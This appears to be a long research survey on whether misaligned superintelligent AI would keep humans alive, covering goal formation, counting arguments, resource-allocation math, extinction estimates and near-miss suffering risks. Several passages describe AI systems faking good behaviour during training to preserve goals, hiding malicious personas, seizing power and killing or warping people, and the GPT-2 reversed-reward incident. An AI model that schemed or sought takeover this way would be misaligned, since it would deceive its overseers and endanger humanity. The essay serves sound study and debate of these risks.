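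Natural selection and machine training both keep what works, regardless of why it works. MIRI adds that both tend to find simple solutions first and build on them, but concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

The analogy between natural selection and AI training fails in several ways. Carlsmith notes that natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development, so training could at least attach motives to those concepts.

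Trainers also choose the situations a model learns from and the behaviour they reward, so training is more like dog breeding than natural selection. *Selective breeding* treats dogs as a fairly reassuring precedent. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should work better still, because it adjusts every weight after each example, whereas breeders must wait for useful variations to appear. But the same post describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with ideal owners who play with them more. These dogs would have a real attachment to something like people, but acting on it would be disastrous for actual people.

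Human learning within a lifetime is another possible comparison, since brains, like AI systems, learn partly by prediction and partly by reward. But developers can choose what to reward in a model, while people can't choose what their brains reward, which sometimes includes bullying and cheating. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* adds that trainers, unlike evolution, can hold their standard constant, for example by always rewarding correct labels on pictures. That is true of a picture classifier but less true of a language model trained in several stages with different rewards.

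The analogy with evolution is still a good reason not to assume that a system has the goals its trainers selected for, but it is weak evidence about how far the system's goals will stray. Evolution's unintended products include love as well as cruelty, so an AI's accidental values might also include some good ones. But people judge love by standards that evolution gave them, and an AI's training would not have shaped the standards by which people judge its values.

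### Alien drives and context-bound drives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with many goals, almost none of them good for people once the AI has the power to satisfy them fully. They think human extinction would follow as a side effect. In their view, a superintelligence would probably pass through a stage of shallow, squirrel-like drives and inherit a mess of badly aimed goals from it. A drive that looks like kindness in today's models might then relate to kindness the way a sweet tooth relates to good nutrition. In a passage of their book that Carlsmith quotes, they add that at least one preference in a large mixture is likely to be open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better by using more matter and energy.

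*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. This is partly fair, but some observations would support their view, for example if small changes to a training recipe produced systems with very different preferences, or if models stopped behaving decently whenever they gained new options. When Carlsmith surveyed the evidence in November 2025, the misbehaving models mostly had recognisable aims, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or completing a task, and none of the worrying cases clearly involved a strange long-term goal. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

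Shard theory predicts a more familiar mixture of goals. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), defines a shard as an influence, built up by past reward, that affects decisions in certain contexts. Suppose you tell a joke and a friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and over time you acquire a "friendship shard" that affects what you do around friends. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* extends the idea to neural networks and suggests that sophisticated shards could bargain with one another. The city's AI might have a concern for patients that is active in clinics and a desire for money that is active in budget meetings, without either being its "real" goal.

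Shard theory would gain support if researchers could predict a model's drives from the contexts in which training rewarded them, and could weaken one drive without affecting the rest. But the drives may not stay separate. According to the behavioral selection model, a patchwork of narrow motives does badly in new situations, so training on varied tasks strengthens more general ones, much as language models learn general patterns instead of memorising text. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives. A system that noticed its concern for patients competing with its desire for money might settle the conflict in favour of either.

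### Counting possible goals

A different argument for expecting bad goals relies on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival. Carlsmith used a similar argument in an earlier report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal.

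Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument, in which a network learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ways to assign an answer to every pair. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of the assignments fit all 992, and nearly all of those give nonsense on other problems. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new sums, but it generalised to them.

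A neural network can fit its training data and still fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary training could have reached the same bad solutions, but it produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples. Gradient descent therefore doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the data, so the number of possible bad goals is weak evidence of how likely they are.

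That defeats the simple counting argument, but it does not show that training will find the intended goal. A system can generalise well and still pursue the wrong goal, as the maze network did. Addition also has one right answer for every new problem, while a chatbot's training data may contain few cases in which being helpful differs from seeming helpful. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but admits that this version is "not especially principled".

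Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a true goal hidden behind its behaviour. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that making the software search harder would probably produce absurd plans, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating, and wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a good argument against assuming that every internal objective leads to plotting, but the absurd plan would still deprive patients of surgery.

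On their view, an AI's goals can be predicted from the behaviour in its training data. They accept that this data may contain contradictory patterns, so their view is compatible with an AI having both good and harmful goals. It would gain support if models in unfamiliar situations kept to patterns found in their training data, and lose support if a model persistently pursued an aim that nothing in the data illustrated.

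### Well-behaved models and later ones

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives an insider's view from the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and worries about their successors. In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three problems would prove catastrophic:

| Possible source of catastrophic misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 |
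|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a bad persona | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long-term tasks in the world | 20–25% |

By November 2025 Hubinger had lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%, because larger pretrained models still acted as predictors rather than agents with their own plans. Bad personas had appeared, but they were easy to catch because they often wrote down their reasoning. Hubinger expects them to become harder to catch as models improve. Training a weak model favours characters closer to fictional robots, because the model imitates a superintelligence badly. A stronger model can imitate its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and a malicious character of this kind would hide much better than one that uses crude blackmail. The model might also alternate between a good character and a bad one.

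Hubinger worries most about training AI on long-term tasks. Running a company for years, for example, rewards gathering resources and influence, and doing it well requires consistently pursuing distant goals. An agent with such goals has a reason to fake good behaviour so that training won't change them. Once the agent is faking, reward no longer corrects its goals, which can stay harmful or drift further. Hubinger thought developers had not yet done much training on long-term tasks, so models' good behaviour up to that point was little evidence against this danger.

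Critics attacked the argument from both sides. In the discussion of Hubinger's essay, one commenter argued that human text gives models a benign starting point and that reinforcement learning is probably too weak to move them away from it. Hubinger had praised Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, calling it a close call whether that model or a typical human would have better values after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky replied in the same comment thread that Anthropic was not "more than one millionth of the way" to giving Claude humane preferences, because whatever now produces its pleasant character would want something else if its options expanded enough.

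Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Hubinger proposes training models on long-term tasks under controlled conditions and examining both their behaviour and their internal workings. If models still cared about others after heavy training to make money, that would suggest the benign starting point is robust. Evidence that they were concealing power-seeking would support Hubinger. The strongest support for Yudkowsky's position would be models that still professed concern for others but had come to favour things no human would recognise as good.

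### Safety without human-like motives

Carlsmith thinks an AI with quite alien motives might still be safe. He accepts that a superintelligence that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would probably create a world of almost no value to people. But developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, but they are still reliable enough to be useful.

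The motives that matter most for this purpose concern actions, not outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying avoids telling lies itself, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. It would refuse to lie now even if refusing led it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI could want more power and still reject every way of taking it. Carlsmith therefore argues that one open-ended preference isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Even an AI with no concern for humans may dislike the necessary actions, or the consequences of failure, more than it wants what a takeover would bring, especially if people have left it few chances to succeed.

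Commercial pressure works against this arrangement, since customers will want AIs that pursue long-term results and a ban on breaking the law makes it harder to earn money. A capable system might also find a harmful plan that its rules don't exclude. Developers can't safely check the result by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over, a problem Carlsmith (2025) calls "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Carlsmith's position would be stronger if AIs kept refusing in many unfamiliar situations and there was good evidence that they weren't faking it, and weaker if ways around the rules kept turning up. Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research, but thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives.

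## Whether some concern for humans would be enough

Suppose that training leaves a superintelligence with mostly unwanted goals and a little concern for people, and that none of its motives stops it from taking control. That concern might still be enough to save them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle about 4 billion galaxies, so even a tiny share would be far more than humanity has ever had. But a little concern doesn't guarantee that the AI would leave people such a share.

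### Dividing everything between people and a project

Let the AI divide all its resources between human welfare, *h*, and some project of its own, *r*, so that *h* + *r* = 1. It gives welfare a weight of 0.01 and the project a weight of 0.99. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before, value is linear, and the AI picks the division that maximises

0.01*h* + 0.99*r*

Moving a unit of resources from the project to people gains 0.01 and loses 0.99, so the system gives people nothing. It would still give them nothing if the weight on their welfare were 0.49.

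Now suppose that each doubling of resources is worth the same as the last doubling. Value is then logarithmic, and the AI maximises

0.01 ln *h* + 0.99 ln *r*

Giving people slightly more resources adds value at the rate 0.01/*h*, and giving the project slightly more adds it at the rate 0.99/*r*. The best division makes the two rates equal, which happens when *h* = 0.01, so people get 1% of everything. If value instead rises with the square root of resources, the same calculation gives people about 0.01%. If the weight measures how much the AI cares about people, it cares about them equally in all these cases.

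The logarithmic result is less reassuring than it looks. Because ln *h* falls without limit as *h* approaches zero, the AI would regard leaving people with nothing as infinitely bad, so the assumption already guarantees them something. The same would hold for a harmful goal, so if the AI gave a weight of 0.01 to some cruel pastime, it would devote 1% of the universe to that too.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have preferences that can never be fully satisfied, because one open-ended preference is enough to make the whole set impossible to satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book, gives the example of a diver who wants a limited amount of oxygen but may always want more wealth.

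This is a good reason to expect an AI to want whatever resources are left over, but not to expect it to neglect goals it can fully satisfy. A diver who wants endless wealth still makes sure of having air first. If an AI's concern for people were like the need for air, urgent until met but requiring few resources, the AI could keep people alive and use the rest for its project.

### Training an AI to want less

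The shape of an AI's preferences could also affect whether it attempts a takeover at all. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Its ideal is the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−α*w*</sup>

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how fast the value of more wealth falls. With α at 0.01, $394 is already worth 0.98, and no amount of wealth is worth more than 1.

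Suppose this AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. People offer it $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay. The takeover has an expected utility of 0.5 and the offer very slightly more, so the AI cooperates. At the same odds, an AI that valued resources linearly would cooperate only if offered about 98% of the universe.

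The arrangement doesn't require the AI to care about people, which is useful if developers can't make it care. But it fails if the AI is almost sure it would win. If the AI thinks a takeover has a 99.9% chance of success and that people are 99% likely to pay, no payment is large enough, because even an infinite one would be worth only 0.99. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this and suggests that deals with earlier, weaker AIs could help people align the later ones.

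Researchers have begun to test the idea. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), they trained models on twelve variants of a constitution (a document describing the character a model should have) that favoured risk aversion, along with three controls. As a side effect, the training strengthened preferences for short-term reward, so they caution developers against using it as a safety layer before anyone understands how such preferences are connected.

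### The price of keeping people alive

An AI with no concern for people would probably kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to capture its power, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) responds to the argument that the solar system is big enough for everyone. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI would give up about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. Both points are fair,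 but Yudkowsky's narrower claim is that the small size of the sacrifice helps only if the AI has some wish to make it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the outcome depends on that wish, which makes him more hopeful. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year, because it would have to avoid wrecking their habitat as it built up its industry. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would outweigh the gain. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, which Christiano puts at $100 a year, on all sorts of things, including respect for gods that most people doubt exist. He could see the chance that an AI would care a little being as low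 as 50%, but not 10%.

Christiano's argument holds even if the AI doesn't value resources logarithmically. Suppose the value it places on its project grows linearly with the resources it uses, but it also counts the survival of the people already alive as a single good, worth as much to it as 1% of the universe. Keeping them alive takes a billionth of the universe's resources, so the AI would do it. It would do the same for any weight above roughly a billionth.

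However, a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is still four galaxies. An AI that valued humanity as much as everything it could do with one galaxy would not give up four to spare it. When a reader raised a similar objection to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Greenblatt answered that he meant a kind of caring that grows with the AI's resources, so that it would give up a billionth of them no matter how much it could do with that share. He thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people.

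Competition between AIs could also make sparing humans riskier for each AI. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that delayed a few days to spare humans could lose such a war, even though the delay would hardly matter to AIs as a group.

### Christiano and Soares on tiny amounts of kindness

*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023) argues against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to care about others. People want ice cream for themselves, and many also want alien minds to enjoy whatever they enjoy. Soares shares this broader wish but thinks it is just as human as the taste for ice cream. People may wish an ant queen well, for example, without her wishing them well in return.

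Christiano replied in the comments that this might be true and still give the wrong impression. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, so he found it odd to be confident that AIs would give less than a trillionth. He argued that natural selection or training would put little pressure on such a small amount of kindness, and that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include some. The counterargument he found most compelling was that evolution had largely stopped shaping humans by the time they became clever, whereas developers will keep training AIs as the AIs become cleverer, so kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious handicap in that training.

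Soares conceded that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find that way. For instance, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive having theirs granted. He also doubted that humans are kind in the sense Christiano's argument required. He thought that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship before giving it what it wanted.

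Christiano answered that people who learn that someone hates the help they're offering usually try something else. An AI wouldn't need a theory of humanity's deepest wishes to discover that people would rather not die. Soares was more worried about creatures that agree to each step and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them, and he now gave this at least one chance in 1,000.

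Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about death. An AI that cared at all about people's preferences would have to misread them badly to miss that people don't want to die. Soares's worry about gradual change is harder to answer, because asking people what they want doesn't protect them if the AI can also influence their answers.

Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of some uglier human trait, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or having power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and was disputing only that it would be indifferent. This is an important limit on his argument, because keeping people alive would take few resources whether the purpose was good or bad.

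### Greenblatt's guesses

Greenblatt attempted numerical estimates in 2025, in what he called "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. All of his figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent, so his count of the dead includes some of the warped survivors Soares describes.

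Like Christiano, he expects that keeping people alive would delay the AIs' industrial expansion by probably less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of their long-run resources. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept the delay, be caught in an industrial race, or never get around to such a minor priority. This leaves about a 70% chance that small motivations exist and suffice (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would be motivated enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive, which slightly improves the odds of survival.

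A small amount of concern for humans offers much less protection against the other ways people could die. The AIs might kill many people to win or keep power, or they might want to kill or drastically alter people for its own sake.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
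| The takeover itself, if industry has not already caused extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |

Combining these, Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about 50% of people to die. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, not a forecast that half of humanity would survive.

The 85% includes both the possibility that the AIs would spare people out of kindness and the possibility that someone else would offer them something in exchange for doing so. The offer might come from aliens that the AIs met later, or from civilisations they could never contact, through "acausal trade", in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself be kind enough to want people alive at roughly 50%. Using that figure instead of 85% lowers the 70% to 40%.

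A reader who liked the structure of the argument put the probability of any caring at all at 10–15% at most, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. The reader gave caring learned in training only 1%. To make an AI value people in a way that held up even when a superintelligence tried to satisfy that value with as few resources as possible, developers would have to get so much right that there would probably be no takeover. If part of the training did stick, the reader expected the result to be crude simulated humans who constantly praised the AI. Replacing the 85% with 10–15% lowers the 70% to about 10%.

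The reader's argument is too strong if it assumes that developers either instil concern for people correctly or fail to instil it. Training on human text and human approval could produce a patchy concern that was too weak to prevent a takeover but still strong enough to matter afterwards. But the simulated admirers are not a far-fetched example of how that concern could go wrong, because developers have already rewarded models for flattery by accident. There is little reason to trust the numbers, since Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, and later lowered it to about 20%.

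### Part of what people value

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI with some good values would treat people the way a kind person with a small budget would. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, they distinguish two cases. An AI could have all human values at a low weight, and would then turn to them once its other goals needed nothing more. Or it could have only some of those values, and might then never produce anything people would want, however many resources it used.

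Yudkowsky and Soares show how much can depend on a single omission by imagining an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty. It would work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to instil everything but novelty would almost certainly be able to stop the AI from acting before they had finished.

Suppose a good life requires both health and novelty, so that its value is health multiplied by novelty. An AI that valued this product logarithmically, with a weight of 0.01, would spend 1% of the universe on lives that had both. An AI that cared only about health could spend the same 1% on perfectly healthy people with no novelty, and the value of their lives would be zero. Doubling its budget would not help, because its definition of a good life leaves out novelty. Mathematicians have proved more general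 results about objectives that leave something out, and some researchers argue that an almost right objective could be worse than a completely wrong one.

Much depends on whether the values of different goods multiply. If health and novelty were added together instead, the healthy people would lose something, but not everything. Some human goods do seem to multiply, since comfort is worth little to someone who is never conscious. Others clearly don't, since many people live good lives without much music or travel.

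Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI could try to give free people what they want and still fail them. It might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love. It might treat all living things as people, give them almost equal weight, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples to show how many ways such an attempt could go wrong, not to predict what an AI would do.

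Like the number of possible goals, the length of the list proves less than it seems to, because training doesn't pick goals or meanings at random. A language model already knows that people who ask for freedom don't usually mean freedom for worms, but it could know the ordinary meaning without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers wouldn't need to list every human value if they could make an AI care about whatever people are trying to do. They think making an AI care in this way is possible in principle but far beyond current training methods.

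*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* says that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since careful designers who understood their work could leave some tolerance for error. But an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% good.

### When one goal changes another

The formulas for dividing resources assume that the AI's goals compete only for resources. Spending more on the project leaves less for people, but it doesn't change what the AI thinks people should be like. Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals to interfere with one another more than this. For example, someone who wants to preserve nature may also want to reduce suffering, and so want to get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and larvae that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly change them to suit its other preferences.

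Such interference would probably increase as an AI became more powerful. A conservationist today can put up a fence but can't redesign a food chain, so whether they would like to makes little practical difference. A superintelligence could act on preferences about people that had no effect while it was answering their questions.

But some kinds of concern would do more than others to keep an AI from interfering with people. An AI that cared about how people turned out would find many things to improve, while one that cared about their consent would have a reason to leave them alone even when it disliked the result. Many people extend something like this second kind of concern to neighbours whose way of life they find absurd, so it is not far-fetched to hope for it in an AI. But the city's AI from the earlier examples, which wants healthy residents and doesn't value their consent, shows how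 easily a measurable good could take its place.

The shape of an AI's preferences may therefore matter less for bare human survival than the arithmetic first suggests. Keeping people alive would take so few resources that even an AI whose value is linear in resources might do it, provided that it cared about the people who already exist and that this concern wasn't negligible compared with the value it placed on whole galaxies. The shape matters much more for how large a share people would get beyond that. Whether they would want the life they were given depends mostly on what the AI cares about, and no weight or formula can make up for an error there. Christiano's evidence is also weakest on this point, since it consists of one kindly species whose members often treat weaker creatures badly.

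Nesov is among the more optimistic about how well people would live if a superintelligence cared about them slightly. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them, and a superintelligence would want nothing from people. If it kept humanity alive, it could look after people extremely well with a tiny fraction of its resources. But they could not take back the rest, and their small share would eventually limit how far they could develop and how long their civilisation could last. Nesov calls this permanent disempowerment and considers it a likely result of building such systems soon. Christiano and Greenblatt both think survival is much more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but they also think that people should try hard to prevent a takeover or that it would make the future much worse, even if nobody died.

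## Whether an almost right objective could be worse than a wrong one

Even slight concern for people might keep them alive, but the near-miss argument holds that an AI with goals close to human values could produce a worse outcome than one with unrelated goals. A near miss is an objective that is almost right but has an error that makes the outcome very bad. An AI that wanted only paperclips would probably kill everyone, but it would not want to create minds like ours. An AI built around human values might create enormous numbers of them, and a mistake about how they should live could fill the universe with suffering.

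*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The AI values three of the four possible outcomes exactly as people do.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
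| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This AI will always crash the trains, whereas one that valued the outcomes at random would do so a quarter of the time. But the example places the error on the worst outcome. Suppose instead that an accident replaced one of the four values, picked at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The AI would cause a crash only if the accident changed the crash outcome's value to more than 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. An almost right objective can therefore be worse than a random one, but in this example it usually won't be unless something makes the error more likely to fall on the worst outcome.

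### A reversed sign and a faulty definition

Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, describes two ways an almost right objective could be worse than a wrong one. In the case he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, *V*, and people tell it to maximise *V*. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer's memory, or a programmer makes a mistake, and the AI maximises −*V* instead, seeking whatever people would consider the worst possible outcome. What the designers got right now makes the outcome worse. For example, if they had taught the AI that insects matter too, it would also torment insects.

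People make similar errors in ordinary life. In 2016 someone sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A colleague asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", but hackers got into the account. As Tomasik points out, a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

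In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it builds suffer from something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Misdirected kindness already does harm on a small scale. Because some Buddhists release captive animals as an act of compassion, hunters trap birds for release and then catch them again, a trade that would not exist if nobody cared about animals.

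The AI with the reversed sign aims to cause suffering, while the AI with the faulty definition causes it by mistake and could meet its goal equally well with healthy minds that fitted its definition. Tomasik therefore expects the second AI to cause far less suffering with the same resources. However, DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that an AI with a flawed idea of happiness could deliberately create as many minds as possible that fit this idea but suffer. Explaining the mistake would not necessarily help, since the AI might understand it without being motivated to correct it.

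### OpenAI's reversed reward

A reversed sign has already occurred in training, with low stakes. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, which means that they were giving an existing model further training for a particular purpose. One aim was to make it continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a second model that predicted how much people would like a text. They then rewarded GPT-2 according to the formula

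*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the opening passage, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the predicted rating. The rest of the formula penalizes drifting away from ordinary language. It compares the probability that the model in training gives the continuation (π) with the probability that the original model gave it (ρ), and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Without the penalty, a model can earn high ratings with text that makes no sense.

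While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to reward the model for low ratings while still holding it to natural language:

−*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line, so that any rater could halt a run that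 was going wrong.

The output was bad instead of random because most of the system still worked. The model could still write fluently, and the ratings still accurately reflected what people disliked. This supports the central step of the near-miss argument, that information about what people want can steer a system toward what they hate. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the output was "maximally bad" only on the raters' scale and the model could not stop anyone from discarding it.

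### Risks of astronomical suffering

Researchers who worry about near misses usually treat them as one kind of suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. A future could fit this definition even if most people in it were not miserable. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, so even a tiny unhappy minority could suffer more than everyone in history combined.

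Some writers use the term "flawed realization" for an objective that mostly matches human values but has a flaw that drastically changes the result. For example, an AI that learned its values from the historical record might learn some that people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave such ideas too much weight could sacrifice a great deal of well-being to them. It might also learn the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

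But Sotala and Gloor also describe ways in which an AI with no interest in human values, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, could cause suffering. This weakens the contrast that the near-miss argument relies on. A superintelligence might build worker agents that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour and evolution's use of it suggests that it may be the simplest. It might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they react and then delete them. The number of suffering minds it would create depends partly on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, it could create vast numbers of them without noticing, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, there might be few.

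### Whether more alignment work raises the risk

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0% or 100%. Without any alignment research, an AI's goals would have nothing to do with human values, and the risk of a near miss would be close to zero. Perfect research would eliminate the risk. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so a little more research could make a near miss more or less likely, depending on which side of the peak the world is on. The curve leaves out all other suffering risks and the benefits of success.

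Tomasik also offers a rough calculation about whether to give an AI the goal of preventing suffering. Let *S* be the most suffering that anyone could create, and suppose the future will contain a millionth of that by default. The goal can then prevent at most 0.000001*S*. If its sign gets reversed with probability *p*, it also adds *pS* in expectation. It therefore does more harm than good if *p* is greater than about one in a million. A goal of making paperclips would be much safer if its sign were reversed, because the future would contain few paperclips by default, and an AI that minimised them could not make things much worse.

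The default of one millionth is only an illustration, and Tomasik calls the calculation, which counts only suffering, simplistic. Someone else might think a flourishing future would be as good as *S* is bad, and expect no such future unless an AI has human values. For them, giving the AI those values has an expected worth of (1 − *p*)*S* − *pS*, which is positive for any *p* below one half. The threshold rises from one in a million to one in two entirely because of the different ethical view.

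Researchers also disagree about which side of the peak the world is on. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, asked other members of the Effective Altruism Forum how they knew their work was not making suffering more likely. A safety researcher who posts as steve2152 compared the problem to throwing darts. The bullseye is a very good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. If darts would otherwise miss the board, slightly better aim could be harmful. But steve2152 thought the darts would hit the board anyway, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they ask, and obvious techniques can achieve that. In that case, better aim mostly brings the dart closer to the bullseye.

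MichaelStJules was not convinced, because each step closer to the right objective might make an AI more interested in conscious minds, and so more likely to create large numbers of them, some of which could suffer. This effect had no obvious stopping point. DiGiovanni similarly thinks that alignment work is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce suffering risks, partly because of near misses and partly because cruel people could use an AI that did what they wanted.

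The way developers now build language models favours steve2152's claim about the default. These models learn about happiness and suffering from human writing whether or not anyone does alignment research, and developers then train them, for commercial reasons, to be helpful. So stopping the research would probably not return the world to the safe left-hand end of Tomasik's curve. Nobody has measured any part of the curve, so it is harder to tell whether the last part slopes steadily downwards.

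### Keeping a system away from the worst outcomes

One response is to design AIs so that no small error could make them aim at something terrible. Yudkowsky proposes this in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which defines a hyperexistential risk as an outcome worse than an AI killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximises human values, *V*, violates this principle even if it works perfectly, because flipping one sign would make it maximise −*V*. Blackmailers could also threaten it with the worst outcome for *V*, which it would concede the most to prevent.

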